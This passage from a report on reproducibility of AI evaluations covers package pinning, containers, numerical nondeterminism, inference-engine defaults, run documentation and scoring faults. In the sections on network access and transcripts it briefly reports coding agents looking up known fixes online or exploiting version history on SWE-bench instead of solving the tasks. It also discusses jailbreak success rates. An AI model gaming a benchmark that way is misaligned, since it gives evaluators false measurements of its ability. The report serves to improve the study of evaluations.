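The studies used different tasks and versions of the agents, so the table does not show that Gemini got worse. The stricter prompt may partly explain the difference, because an agent that has to name an exact version of every package has more chances to name one that does not exist or that conflicts with another. Python projects with longer declarations did fail more often at the first attempt, but Vangala and Malik did not test the effect of the prompt.

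To see which packages a program really used, the researchers recorded every file that it opened while running. They then compared the declared packages with the used ones by means of two measures:

precision = packages both declared and used / packages declared

recall = packages both declared and used / packages used

Suppose a file declares 8 packages, the program uses 12, and 6 appear on both lists. Precision is 6/8, or 0.75, because the program doesn't use two of the declared packages. Recall is 6/12, or 0.5, because the file omits six packages the program uses.

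For Python, average precision was 0.944 and average recall 0.713. The agents declared few packages that their programs did not use, but left out more than a quarter of those that they did. JavaScript was far worse, at 0.413 and 0.258. (The C++ figures mean little, because many C++ libraries become part of the finished program and leave no separate file to record.)

The packages most often missing from the Python files were python-dateutil, pytz and six, all of which are installed along with pandas. Omissions like these don't stop a program from running today, but they leave the package versions open, so the program may behave differently next year.

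Both measures ignore versions, because the researchers removed the version numbers before comparing the lists. A file with the right names and the wrong versions would therefore get a perfect score. Recording one run also misses packages that the program loads only under certain conditions, such as the package for an alternative judge model in an evaluation.

The choice of packages also varied between runs. Claude Code received each of the 50 Python tasks three times, in fresh conversations, and never declared the same set of packages all three times for any task. On average, two of its lists for the same task shared only 11% of their combined packages. Researchers who use an agent to write an evaluation script therefore need to keep the dependency file from the run that produced their results, because the agent will probably produce a different file if asked again.

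### Do strict pins do more harm than good?

Exact pins have drawbacks. An old release keeps the security holes that later ones fix, and a pinned certifi may still include a certificate authority that is no longer trusted. An old release may also have no file that works with a current version of Python, so a declaration that worked in 2023 can fail to install in 2026. If two evaluations in a shared collection pin different versions of one package, they can't share an environment. Even upper limits, which are looser than pins, can make dependencies harder to manage, according to pip's guidance.

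These are good reasons not to pin everything in software that other people build on. But a published score should come with a record of what produced it. Authors can give version ranges in the dependency declaration for people who want to extend the benchmark, and add a lockfile for people who want to check the score. The checklist in *Benchmark of Benchmarks* calls only for exact versions of critical packages. That would have prevented the failures of the four repositories that gave no version, but it leaves the versions of indirect dependencies open.

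When an old pinned version no longer installs, the installer usually reports an error, so the user knows something is wrong. If a package is unpinned, a new version can change a default or a rounding rule while the script still finishes normally. The installation error is preferable in evaluation code because wrong numbers often look plausible.

The security risk depends on what the old code does. A script that rescores saved replies on a machine without internet access carries very little risk. The risk is higher for an evaluation that runs programs written by the model or holds a valuable API key, and anyone who needs old packages for such an evaluation should run them in an isolated container.

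Before updating, maintainers can install the old and new lockfiles side by side, score the same saved replies with both, and compare each verdict. If a verdict changes, they can trace the change to a package before they publish new scores next to old ones. This covers the scorer and the analysis script, but checking for changes in how the code calls the model requires comparing the requests separately.

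## Execution environments: why the same code can give different scores

A lockfile fixes the Python packages, but an evaluation also depends on the machine that runs it, and often on a model hosted on someone else's machine. Two people with the same code and packages can therefore get different scores. Suppose a script tests a model on the first 100 task files in a folder. Python lists the files in whatever order the operating system supplies, so the script may pick different tasks on two machines, and both scores will look reasonable.

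That fault is easy to fix, because the author only has to sort the list. Other parts of the environment are harder to control:

| Part of the environment | How it can change a score | What a reviewer can check |
|---|---|---|
| Operating system and system libraries | File order or a missing program affects which tasks run or pass | Whether the script sorts its files, and whether the authors published a container |
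| GPU and driver | Different rounding can make the model choose different words | Type and number of GPUs, driver version, number format |
| Inference engine, the program that runs the model | Default settings alter the prompt or the choice of words | Engine and version, and the exact input that reaches the model |
| Memory and time limits | The system stops tasks that the model might have finished | The limits for each task, and how many tasks hit them |
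| Network access | An agent can download a published answer | Network rules, and the commands in the agent's transcripts |
| Remote model | The provider changes or withdraws it | Provider, exact model name, dates and saved replies |

### What a container keeps fixed

A container supplies the system libraries. Docker, the most widely used container tool, builds the packaged file system, or image, from a recipe called a Dockerfile. A short Dockerfile might start from a ready-made base image such as `python:3.13-slim`, copy in the dependency file and install the listed packages with pip.

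Everyone who downloads a finished Docker image gets the same files, but the result of building one from a Dockerfile depends on the date. The maintainers of `python:3.13-slim` move that tag to a new image when they release an update, and pip installs the newest package versions that the dependency file allows. Authors can prevent both changes by specifying the base image by its hash and giving pip a lockfile, although a command that installs system packages may still fetch newer versions.

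In *Docker Does Not Guarantee Reproducibility*, Malka, Zacchiroli and Zimmermann (2026) measured how much Docker images change when they are rebuilt. They repeated 5,298 builds that had succeeded on GitHub between July and October 2023. Less than two years after the original builds, only 3,836 (72%) still worked. Of the 1,096 pairs of old and new images whose packages could be compared, 70 (6%) had the same version of every package. In half of the pairs, at least 22.6% of the packages had changed version.

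Solarin (2026), in *It's Not Just Timestamps*, applied a stricter test to 2,000 GitHub repositories with Dockerfiles. Only 56% produced an image, and 2.7% of those were bit-for-bit identical when rebuilt without special settings. The second figure matters less for evaluations, because images that differ only in their timestamps can still give the same score. A changed package version is a more serious concern. Both samples cover software in general, so they show what to expect from an ordinary Dockerfile, not from one that a careful evaluation team wrote to keep working over time.

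Publishing the image itself is safer, but images disappear too. Malka and colleagues could identify the original location of 3,620 images, and 2,079 of those were no longer available. Authors who want an image to stay available after the project ends should put a copy in a research archive.

Even a saved image doesn't fix the whole environment, because a container uses the operating system kernel and GPU driver of the machine it runs on. An image built for one type of processor may not run on another. If the program downloads a dataset or a model's weights when it starts, it gets whatever is online that day. A reviewer can find such downloads by running the container with the network switched off.

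### Fully specified builds

Nix and Guix are package managers that control the build more strictly. A Nix recipe lists every input to a package, including its source code, its libraries and the build script. Nix computes a hash from these inputs and stores the package in a folder named after the hash, so changing any input produces a separate package. The build runs in a sandbox that can access only what the recipe lists.

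In *Does Functional Package Management Enable Reproducible Builds at Scale?*, Malka, Zacchiroli and Zimmermann (2025) rebuilt 709,816 packages from 17 snapshots of the main Nix collection taken between 2017 and 2023. More than 99% built successfully. Between 69% and 91% matched the originals bit for bit, except in June 2020, when a change in pip made most Python packages differ. So Nix does not guarantee identical files, and *Nix* (2026) suggests that "repeatable" would describe it better than "reproducible".

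The gap between Nix's 99% and Docker's 72% is partly due to how the researchers ran the tests. The Nix builds took their source code and dependencies from the Nix project's store of past builds, while the Docker builds had to download theirs from wherever the Dockerfile pointed. Nix users normally have access to that store too, so they get the same advantage as long as someone maintains it.

For a typical evaluation paper, an archived image with a lockfile is probably enough, and more researchers know how to use one than know Nix or Guix. Nix or Guix is worth the extra work if other people will need to rebuild the environment years later with one package changed. Neither can ensure that the GPU's arithmetic or a model on a company's server stays the same.

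### How rounding changes an answer

As with the numpy update described earlier, the order of addition can change the result of a long sum, because computers round at each step. Suppose a machine keeps three significant digits, and a model is choosing between two words. The first word's score is 10.0 + 0.04 + 0.04 + 0.04 + 0.04, and the second word's score is 10.1.

| Order of addition | Calculation | First word's score | Model's choice |
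|---|---|---|---|
| Left to right | 10.0 + 0.04 = 10.04, which rounds to 10.0, and the same happens three more times | 10.0 | Second word |
| Small numbers first | The four small numbers make 0.16, and 10.0 + 0.16 = 10.16, which rounds to 10.2 | 10.2 | First word |

Real models often work with numbers nearly this coarse. Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?*, note that BF16, a common 16-bit number format, stores 1.00012 as exactly 1. They also show a real case in which a model's most probable next word changed between two runs on the same question. In one run, "know" had a probability of 49.75% and "have" 43.91%. In the other, "have" led by 46.65% to 46.64%. A model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time and bases each on all the earlier ones, so a single different token can change the rest of the answer.

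The order of addition often changes because of other people's requests, according to *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (September 2025), an article by the AI company Thinking Machines Lab. A server handles several prompts in a batch because this is faster. Each GPU core can compute a whole sum by itself when the batch is large, but a small batch would leave some cores idle, so the software splits each sum among several cores and then adds the partial results. The same prompt can therefore produce slightly different numbers at busy and quiet times.

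To see the effect, the company sent one prompt, "Tell me about Richard Feynman", 1,000 times to a large open model at temperature 0, the setting at which a model always chooses the most probable token. The model gave 80 different answers. All 1,000 responses were identical for the first 102 tokens, and then 992 continued with "Queens, New York" and 8 with "New York City". When the company rewrote the calculations so that the order of addition no longer depended on the batch, all 1,000 responses were the same. The fix is slower. In a separate test with a smaller model, the best version took 42 seconds for work that normally took 26.

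Yuan and colleagues attribute the changing order to the way a GPU schedules work that runs in parallel. Thinking Machines Lab rejects this explanation for a language model's main calculations, because a GPU that repeats the same multiplication on the same data gets exactly the same result every time. *The Silent Hyperparameter* (Pape, Evertz and Schönherr, 2026) reports experiments with six inference programs that mostly fit that view. When requests were sent one at a time, repeated runs on three of the four benchmarks usually gave exactly the same score. But the paper also reports that timing does matter in one program, LMDeploy, because it picks arbitrarily between tokens with equal scores.

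### How much rounding and hardware move scores

Yuan and colleagues ran four models under 12 combinations of GPU type, number of GPUs and batch size, always at temperature 0. The results for DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, a small model that reasons at length before answering, varied the most. The table shows the standard deviation of its accuracy across the 12 combinations, in percentage points, on two mathematics benchmarks:

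| Number format | AIME'24 | MATH500 |
|---|---|---|
| BF16 (16 bits) | 9.15 | 1.04 |
| FP16 (16 bits, finer rounding) | 5.74 | 1.12 |
| FP32 (32 bits) | 0 | 0.12 |

A standard deviation of 9.15 means that the best and worst of the 12 scores were at least 17 points apart. AIME'24 has only 30 questions, however, so one changed answer moves the score by 3.3 points. On the 500 questions of MATH500, the same model's scores varied by only about one point. Calculating in FP32 removes nearly all of the variation but takes more time and memory. (The researchers offer a compromise that stores the model in 16 bits and calculates in 32.)

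On easier benchmarks, the wording of answers can change a lot while the score hardly moves. Verma (2026), in *Inference for Reasoning Models*, tested prefix caching, which saves time by reusing calculations when prompts begin with the same text. Three models answered five sets of 200 school mathematics questions with the cache on and off. The cache changed the text of 34% to 47% of answers, depending on the model, but average accuracy moved by less than one point. Between 1.1% and 2.0% of answers went from right to wrong, and a similar share went from wrong to right.

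An average can therefore be stable even when individual verdicts change. A model that refuses a dangerous request once at temperature 0 may still answer the same request when the server is busier, so a claim that it always refuses that request needs repeated trials.

### Defaults in the inference engine

Rounding is not the main cause of the largest score gaps between engines. Pape and colleagues ran five open models on five engines and, as a reference, on Hugging Face's transformers library, with the same GPU and settings. On GSM8K, a set of school math problems, the DeepSeek model scored 78.47% with transformers and 61.87% with Ollama, a popular engine for running models on one's own computer.

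Most of this gap came from two Ollama defaults. The first penalized repeated words, which hurts a model that works through a problem step by step, and turning it off raised accuracy by 11.67 points. The second added an extra start marker to the prompt, even with the option that was supposed to prevent it. Removing the marker raised accuracy by 7.35 points in a separate test. By comparison, switching from H100 to L40 GPUs changed this model's score by no more than 0.7 points on any engine.

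After the researchers corrected such defaults, smaller differences remained, often a few points on a science benchmark with 198 questions. No single optimization consistently raised or lowered scores.

Safety scores can also vary between engines. On JailbreakBench, the attack success rate for the DeepSeek model varied by 8.9 points, far more than the 1.7-point gap in the earlier timeout example. Llama 3.1 8B consistently resisted the attacks. Pape and colleagues traced causes only on the mathematics and science benchmarks, so the jailbreak gap could come from defaults, rounding or both.

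Engines also have bugs, many of which do not crash the program. *A First Look at Bugs in LLM Inference Engines* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) classified 929 bugs from five engines and found that more than 35% had symptoms other than a crash, such as wrong output. A reviewer who knows the engine's version can look up its known bugs, but this information is often missing. Among 2,257 papers that ran models locally but published no code, Pape and colleagues found that only 36% named the engine.

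### Memory, time and the network

In tests of coding agents, the environment is part of the task. The model writes programs, installs packages and runs tests inside a container, and the evaluator sets the memory and time limits. Container systems have two memory settings, the amount they reserve for a task and the amount at which they kill it. If an evaluator sets both to the same value, a brief spike in memory use above that value ends the task.

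Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* (2026) describes a test of this on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a benchmark of tasks on the command line that recommends an amount of memory and processing power for each task. The company ran the same Claude model with six levels of resources:

| Limit | Tasks lost to infrastructure errors | Score compared with the strictest limit |
|---|---|---|
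| Exactly the recommended amount | 5.8% | – |
| Three times that amount | 2.1% | No significant change |
| No limit | 0.5% | 6 points higher |

More memory let the agent use methods that had not been possible before, such as installing large packages, and fewer crashes alone do not explain the rise in score. Going from the recommended amount of memory to three times as much prevented many crashes but made no significant difference to the score, since most of the tasks that no longer crashed failed anyway. Removing the limit altogether reduced errors by only another 1.6 points, yet the score rose by almost 4 points. In one statistics task, some models start by installing data analysis libraries and run out of memory before they write any code, while others write the mathematics themselves and need much less memory.

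A generous memory limit makes the benchmark easier, and a strict one favors agents that use little memory. Either is a legitimate test, but scores from the two are not comparable. Anthropic recommends stating both memory settings and leaving enough room between them to absorb spikes, but not enough to raise scores. Three times the recommended amount met that condition on Terminal-Bench. The effect was smaller on SWE-bench, where agents fix bugs in real software, with five times the memory raising the score by 1.54 points. Anthropic repeated the main finding on several of its own models but did not test other companies' models rigorously.

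Limits on reply length can matter even more. Verma ran one model on GSM8K with a limit of 256 tokens per reply and got 51.55% accuracy, because the limit cut off 59.2% of the replies. A 512-token limit cut off only 3.0%, and accuracy was 92.04%. A reviewer who sees a surprisingly low score should first count how many replies ended at the limit.

Network access can raise an agent's score by letting it look up the answer. Cursor, a company that makes AI coding tools, examined successful runs by Anthropic's Opus 4.8 Max on SWE-bench Pro, another bug-fixing benchmark. In 63% of them, the agent had retrieved the known fix instead of working it out. When Cursor restricted internet access and hid the software's version history, which can also contain the fix, the model's score fell from 87.1% to 73.0%. Cursor made both changes together, so the result does not show how much of the drop came from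 restricting internet access.

### Models on someone else's server

An evaluator who calls a model over the internet usually cannot see the engine, the GPU or the batch size, and the provider may change any of them without notice. Zhao and colleagues studied evaluation harnesses and found that connections to remote models caused 48.5% of the reported problems with preparing a model. These problems included changed endpoints (the addresses at which providers offer their models), failed logins and limits on the number of requests.

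A changed address usually causes an error, but the only sign of a changed model may be different answers. Some providers return a system fingerprint with each reply, a code that should change when they alter the system behind the model. Pape and colleagues advise saving it with the date and the other details of the run. A router is a service that passes each request to one of several providers, so two prompts in the same test may go to different companies' machines. Evaluators who use one should record which provider answered each request and whether the router retried any requests.

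Even the speed of a remote service can affect results. Anthropic noticed that pass rates on agent tasks varied with the time of day, probably because replies arrive more slowly when traffic is heavy, but did not measure the effect. Running the evaluation on several days would average out some of this variation.

### What authors can promise

Authors should say which kind of reproduction their materials allow. The strictest kind, identical output, is realistic only for a model whose weights are public, run on the same type of GPU with the same engine and a fixed order of calculation. Verma lists what researchers must record for an exact replay, including the number format, the state of the cache and the other requests in the batch, and warns that even a complete record does not guarantee a match. Identical output is useful for tracking down a bug, but few readers of a safety paper need it.

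Authors can more practically promise a score within a stated tolerance. To set it, they can run the evaluation several times, vary the conditions that another team could not match, and report the spread. A single tolerance for every benchmark, such as the 5% that Inspect Evals uses, would have been too tight for the DeepSeek model on AIME'24 and looser than necessary on MATH500. The tolerance also has to suit the claim, since a reproduction that allows five points either way cannot confirm that one model is two points safer than another. For agent benchmarks, Anthropic suggests being skeptical of differences of less than 3 points unless the test conditions are documented and matched.

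If a provider may change or withdraw the model, researchers can promise only a saved log that others can rescore. They have to include the scorer with the log, because a different scorer can give a very different result. Verma scored one fixed set of replies with three rules for finding the final answer, and accuracy ranged from 54.59% to 90.37%. When a remote model is the judge, as in StrongREJECT, the log also has to include the judge's full replies, because the provider could withdraw the judge too.

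## Documentation, and disagreements between the paper and the code

A saved log helps a later reviewer only if the reviewer knows which model, prompts and version of the code produced it. *Benchmark of Benchmarks* looked most closely at installation guides, which explain how to start a program but don't usually explain how a paper's authors ran it to get their score. An outsider needs to know both to check that score.

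### What to record about a run

The nearest thing to an official list comes from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. Besides the model version, provider, settings and commit hash, it asks evaluators to record the prompt templates and the scoring configuration, and to log the judge as well as the model. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for chemical and biological evaluations, also asks for the agent's tools and the limits on its resources. *SafeLLM4SE* (2026), a standard for evaluations of AI in software engineering, adds the date and time of the run and the number of executions. With exclusions and data preparation included, the record looks like this:

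| Item | What to write down |
|---|---|
| Model | Exact identifier, provider, date and time, and whether its safeguards were on |
| Prompts | Full text, and the chat template, which adds the markers that separate the user's words from the model's |
| Sampling | Temperature, limit on reply length, reasoning effort |
| Attempts | How many per task, and how they combine into one verdict |
| Agent | Tools, network access, limits on time, memory and tokens |
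| Scorer | Version of the scoring code, and the judge model with its prompt and settings |
| Data | Benchmark version, and any filtering, sampling or reordering |
| Exclusions | How many tasks the authors dropped, and why |
| Code | Commit hash |

The number of attempts per prompt can matter more than anything else in the table. If a jailbreak works on a certain model one time in ten, whatever the prompt, an evaluator who tries each prompt once will report an attack success rate of about 10%. One who tries each prompt ten times, and counts it as a success if any attempt works, will report 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65%. A reader who doesn't know the number of attempts can't tell whether a paper has measured the success rate of a casual user or a persistent one.

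Missing information about an agent's tools has misled professional evaluators. In 2025, CAISI, the AI testing center at NIST, discovered that it was running the coding benchmark SWE-bench Verified with internet access while other groups ran it without. It learned this from transcripts the other groups had posted, because the benchmark's documentation did not clearly state a preferred setup. In Cursor's test of a related benchmark, blocking access to both the internet and the version history lowered one model's score by 14 points.

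An unnamed scoring formula can also lead to a false conclusion. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts a text, and researchers use it to check how much compression harms a model. The calculation divides the model's total error by the length of the text, which some programs count in tokens and others in words. *Every Eval Ever* (Batzner, Nelaturu and colleagues, 2026) reports that the same predictions from Llama-2-7B give a perplexity of 5.47 by tokens and 8.79 by words. Someone who measured 8.79 on a compressed version of the model and compared it with a published 5.47 would conclude that compression had done serious harm, when it might have done none.

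Preparing the data can change which questions the model gets. Batzner and colleagues reran three models on 14 benchmarks from Stanford University's HELM harness and compared the results with HELM's published records item by item. They could not compare any items on one benchmark, because a change in row order somewhere in the data-processing software had caused the same procedure to select different test items.

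A harness can write most of this record automatically. *JudgeArena* (2026) describes a tool that saves a file with each run, containing the commit, the exact command, the start and end times, a hash of the prompt and the settings used, including defaults. It also stores a hash of the sampled items' row numbers to confirm that two runs covered the same subset. This check could miss a fault like the one in the HELM rerun, so hashing the items' text is safer, because the same row numbers can point to different items after a reordering.

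Few published scores come with such a record. *Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) examined 50,461 combinations of model, benchmark and metric in a public collection of results and found that 96.5% lacked at least one of the few settings needed to attempt a rerun. Temperature was missing from 93.9%, and every result for an agent lacked both the evaluation plan and the limits. For 180 pairs of model and benchmark, the collection had scores from both the developer and an outside group. The developers' entries gave none of the basic settings, and the outside groups' entries gave 16.6% of them.

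Many of these entries come from leaderboards, so some of the missing settings may be in papers that the collection did not draw on, but anyone comparing the scores would still have to find them. The scores often differ enough to need explaining. Where several organizations had reported the same metric for the same model, their scores differed by more than the study's 5% threshold in 94 of 181 cases.

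### When the text and the program differ

A complete description can still be wrong. Baumgärtner and Gurevych (2026), in *SciCoQA*, define a paper-code discrepancy as a meaningful conflict between the method that a paper describes and the one that its code carries out. They distinguish three types, which the earlier jailbreak example can illustrate:

| Type | Example |
|---|---|
| Difference: the code does something else | The paper says that it excludes timeouts, but the code counts them as refusals |
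| Paper omission: the code has an important step that the paper leaves out | The paper never mentions timeouts, and the code drops them |
| Code omission: the paper describes a step that the code lacks | The paper says that it removed duplicate prompts, but no script does so |

A discrepancy between the paper and the code is a separate fault from a bad method or a broken program. Counting timeouts as refusals is a defensible rule, and the code may apply it perfectly, but readers will still misunderstand the score if the paper doesn't describe the rule. Baumgärtner and Gurevych don't count ordinary bugs, settings that the user can change from the command line, or routine engineering details as discrepancies. In scoring code, bugs and discrepancies can be hard to tell apart. If a paper specifies intersection over union and its code computes recall, either label seems fair.

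To collect real cases, the two researchers gathered 10,636 issues (public problem reports) from 1,890 GitHub repositories linked to papers. A small language model picked out 232 that seemed to describe a discrepancy, and 59 of these passed a manual check. The researchers also had GPT-5 search 171 reports by people who had tried to reproduce a published paper. It found 132 candidates, of which 65 were kept. A final round of checks left 92 discrepancies from 72 papers. Just over half (55%) were classed as differences. About half of the 92 concerned the algorithm or the loss (the quantity a model learns to reduce in training), and the rest fell into four other categories, including evaluation. The researchers also created 543 artificial discrepancies by having GPT-5 alter the code of 204 papers.

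Because the collection began with complaints, it can't show how common discrepancies are. Other studies give a rough idea, though none of them concerns safety evaluations:

- *Automated Table Reproduction via Code Generation* (2026) found 20 inconsistencies between published results and released materials, in 13 papers that made up 57% of those studied. Authors confirmed 14 of the 16 that the researchers reported to them.
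- *Do Papers Tell the Whole Story?* (2026) found an average inconsistency ratio of about 22% across 44 bioinformatics projects.
- *ReproBridge* (2026) reports 238 contradictions between papers and their code, all flagged by AI agents. Nobody has checked these by hand.

A discrepancy between the paper and the code does not show which is wrong. In 9 of the 20 inconsistencies in the table reproduction study, the released code or data differed from what the authors had used for the paper. The published number may then be right and the repository wrong, and a commit hash would have shown which version to run. Discrepancies can also arise innocently when one person writes the code and another the paper, or when the authors simplify a step for readability. *ReproBridge*, a tool for rebuilding experiments, flags conflicts such as a learning rate ten times higher in the code than in the paper, and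 follows the paper. That makes sense for testing the method as described, but a reviewer checking a published score has to run the code that produced it. If the paper describes something else, the authors should correct the text.

Batzner and colleagues note that published scores for the LLaMA 65B model on MMLU, a widely used multiple-choice test of knowledge, include both 63.7 and 48.8 because the evaluators used different harnesses. One harness might check which of the letters A to D the model gives the highest probability, while another compares the probabilities of the full answers. A report that names only "MMLU" leaves out which method was used, so this disagreement is close to a paper omission. A rival model that scored 55 would look clearly worse than LLaMA 65B if compared with the first score and clearly better if compared with the second.

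### How many discrepancies models can find

Baumgärtner and Gurevych gave 22 language models each paper with its code and asked for a list of discrepancies. The best two, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5 Mini, found 43 of the 92 real cases (46.7%). Models found code omissions most easily and paper omissions least easily. A reader can find a code omission by checking the code for each step the paper describes, but finding a paper omission means deciding which of thousands of undocumented details the paper should have mentioned. Models also did worse on long inputs. Most did worst on the newest papers, which they could not have seen in training, and this is a drawback for reviewing new evaluations.

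Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Dude*, improved on this by searching in both directions. Some of their agents list the paper's claims and look for each one in the code. Others start from the code, pick out choices that seem important and look for them in the paper. Further steps check whether an agent has read more into a claim than the paper states, and discard trivial findings. With GPT-5.4, their percentages convert to these counts:

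| Method | Found, of 92 | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| One agent | 54 | 5 |
| Several agents searching in both directions, without the extra steps | 69 | 24 |
| The full system | 74 | 5 |

On 20 recent conference papers, the full system reported 45 valid discrepancies and 3 invalid ones, while the single agent reported 29 valid and 3 invalid, but it is unknown how many discrepancies both missed. The full system used only 7% more tokens than the single agent.

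The figures for the 92 known cases also depend on what people had already noticed. When Baumgärtner and Gurevych checked the models' extra findings for 20 papers, the total for those papers rose to 129 discrepancies, more than six per paper. Their dataset contains only papers with at least one discrepancy, so a typical paper may have fewer. GPT-5 had found 51% of that larger set, and its true share must be lower if there are discrepancies that no model found. If such a tool finds no discrepancies, that is therefore weak evidence that the paper and code agree, but a discrepancy it reports is usually worth following up.

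### Version numbers and changelogs

Benchmarks change after publication, so a reported score should include the benchmark's version as well as its name. Inspect Evals' *Task Versioning* gives each task a number and a letter, such as 2-A. The number goes up whenever a change could make new scores incomparable with old ones, for example a new prompt, a different dataset, a change to the scoring or a bug fix that affects results. The letter advances when a change could break the commands people use to run the task. A single change can do both, for example moving a task from 1-C to 2-D. Every new version also needs a dated entry in the task's changelog.

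Inspect Evals' *Comparing Evaluation Results Over Time* shows why this matters with MLE-Bench, which tests agents on machine learning competitions. Version 3-A, from February 19, 2026, dropped a competition that was no longer available. A week later, version 4-B raised the time limit for each task to six minutes. The guide then imagines someone who tested GPT-4o on version 3 and GPT-5 on version 4:

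| Model | Version 3 | Version 4 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 90.9% | 92.0% |
| GPT-5 | 94.0% | 95.5% |

These invented figures are the share of valid submissions. Comparing 90.9% with 95.5% would credit the newer model with 4.6 points, part of which comes from the longer time limit. The guide offers two remedies: run the old model again on the new version, or install the old version for the new model. The first costs money, and the second keeps any faults that the update fixed. (With standard errors of 4 to 7 points, none of the differences in the table would mean much anyway.)

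Other version numbers are less helpful for comparing scores. Inspect Evals' *Versioning and Changelog Policy* classifies a scorer fix as a "patch" to the whole package, the smallest kind of update, which changes only the last of three numbers. A user might reasonably assume that a patch doesn't change scores. Terminal-Bench's *Versioning* also uses three numbers, so a paper that gives only the first two, such as 2.0, doesn't identify the patch. In both cases, the commit hash identifies the exact version of the code.

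### Why transcripts are worth keeping

A transcript is the full record of what the model received and produced, including an agent's commands. If someone finds a fault in the scorer, rescoring old transcripts costs at most the judge model's fees, while repeating the runs costs much more. Batzner and colleagues conservatively estimate that reproducing the runs in their collection would cost hundreds of thousands of dollars.

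SWE-bench's repository holds logs of the submissions to its leaderboard, and the benchmark has already benefited from them. CAISI reports that after researchers discovered that agents could exploit the software's version history, others went back through the logs to assess how much this had affected the rankings.

Reviewers can also use transcripts to explain odd scores. In HELM's official records, one model's replies to a reasoning test were empty and scored zero. When Batzner and colleagues ran the same model, it gave real answers and scored low, but above zero. The zeros came from a problem in serving the model, which nobody could have seen from the average score.

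Rescoring cannot fix a fault in the run itself. If an agent had internet access or ran out of time, the transcript doesn't show what the agent would have done otherwise. Evaluators should also label each log as a debugging, development or final run, as the International Network advises. Otherwise, a reader may mistake a discarded trial for the published result.

### Prompts and tasks that cannot be public

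Some of this material is dangerous to publish. A full set of successful jailbreaks could help attackers, and questions about chemical weapons may teach readers something dangerous. Other material is harmless but loses its value once public, because developers may train later models on it, deliberately or not. These are good reasons to withhold prompts, tasks and transcripts, but they rarely apply to the rest of the record, such as the temperature, the number of attempts, the lockfile and the code that computes the percentages.

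ISED's *What information should AI evaluators share?*, guidance from Canada's industry department, recommends different levels of detail for different audiences. For the jailbreak example, that might mean:

| Audience | Material |
|---|---|
| Public | Settings, versions, scoring and analysis code, exclusions, a verdict for each numbered prompt, a few invented prompts |
| Trusted bodies, such as government institutes | The real prompts, replies and judge logs, under controls |
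| The model's developer | The attacks that worked, so that it can fix them |

With the numbered verdicts, anyone can recompute the attack success rate and see how the authors treated timeouts. The authors can also publish a hash of the withheld file, so that a trusted reviewer can later confirm it is the one used in the paper. But only someone with access to the replies can check whether the judge's verdicts on them are correct.

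ISED suggests keeping part of a test set private when the test is at risk of leaking into training data. A model that does much better on the public part was probably trained on it. ISED adds that a small private part offers limited protection, since developers can generate new training material from the public part. CAISI suggests releasing transcripts for a representative subset of tasks, so that outsiders can look for cheating while the other tasks stay secret.

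Some organizations withhold the whole test. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* describes DualChem, a set of 600 chemistry questions from Scale AI and CAISI, now called CAISSI. The data is private, but the public knows the topics, how experts wrote and reviewed the questions, and that the best models reach about 67% accuracy. NIST's new testing program goes further, according to MeriTalk's *NIST Launches AI Technology Evaluation Program*. Developers submit their models, and NIST runs them on data the developers never see. Withholding the data protects the test well, but outsiders must rely on the organization's own checks of its scoring code unless it publishes that code or lets an independent reviewer read it in confidence.

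## Faults in harnesses and scoring code

Users of public evaluation software report some of its faults as GitHub issues. Zhao and colleagues collected 19,638 issues for the 57 harnesses in their study. These issues show where users run into trouble, but they are a poor guide to how often scores are wrong.

### What users of 57 harnesses report

An issue can be a bug report, a request for a new feature or a question. Two researchers labeled a random sample of 377 issues by hand, noting which of the five stages of an evaluation each issue concerned and what caused it. They then revised the instructions for a language model, Claude Haiku 4.5, until its labels closely matched their agreed labels, and used it to label the rest. After they dropped issues that did not affect the running of an evaluation, 16,560 remained. They seem to have revised and tested the instructions on the same sample, so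 the model may be less accurate on the other issues.

The specification stage, in which a harness connects to models, datasets and judges, accounts for 41.4% of the issues. The causes across all stages were:

| Cause | Share of issues |
|---|---|
| Missing feature | 24.3% |
| Missing or outdated documentation | 20.3% |
| Missing checks on inputs, outputs or the program's state | 17.2% |
| Algorithmic error (the code runs but gives a wrong result) | 8.3% |
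| Change or outage in an outside package or service | 7.6% |
| Other or unclassified | 22.5% |

Algorithmic errors account for about 1,370 issues. Their share looks small partly because nearly half of all issues concern missing features or documentation. Without those, algorithmic errors would make up about 15%. In the assessment stage, where the harness scores the replies, algorithmic error is the most common cause of issues, at 25.9%.

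Few harnesses have features that would help users notice a wrong score. Only 13 of the 57 (22.8%) estimate the uncertainty of their scores, and only 5 (8.8%) can alert the user when a score drops between runs. Without such an alert, users can mistake a scorer broken by an update for a slightly worse model.

### Why wrong scores rarely become issues

Unlike a crash, a wrong score doesn't stop the user's work or produce an error message to paste into a report, so users report it only if they already doubt the number and have something to compare it with.

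The silent errors that Zhao and colleagues describe were mostly large. One harness scored a small Llama model as nearly perfect at summarizing long documents, and a user caught the error by looking up published results. In another case, the same model scored 0.615 on a trivia benchmark in one program and 0.070 in another. A fault that lowered a score from 0.61 to 0.58 would probably have gone unnoticed.

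Suppose a harness has ten faults that crash it and ten that quietly change scores. If users report nine of the crashes and two of the wrong scores, scoring faults make up 18% of the reports but half of the faults. Users who cannot install a harness also never see its wrong scores. Because the 8.3% is a share of complaints, scoring faults could make up a much larger share of all faults.

The count also ignores severity, so a question about installation counts the same as a bug that misclassified more than 8,000 answers. That bug affected BBQ, a benchmark of social bias that includes questions for which the right answer is that the text doesn't say. One harness looked for these "unknown" answers at fixed positions in a list, and the errors occurred when someone ran it on data with a different layout.

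### Scorers that misread a reply

Many scorers have to find the answer in the model's text before they can mark it. *SecOPD* (2026), which presents a method for training models to resist prompt injection, examined whether the training had harmed a model's mathematics. The paper reviewed 46 answers that the scorer had marked wrong on problems the original model had solved. Twelve (26.1%) were correct, but the scorer had failed to extract them or had rejected their format. That reduces the apparent losses from 46 to 34.

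The audit covers only problems where the scorer accepted the original model's answer. The scorer may also have rejected some of that model's correct answers, and those problems would not be among the 46. So the audit shows that the scorer makes mistakes, but not how much the training really reduced accuracy.

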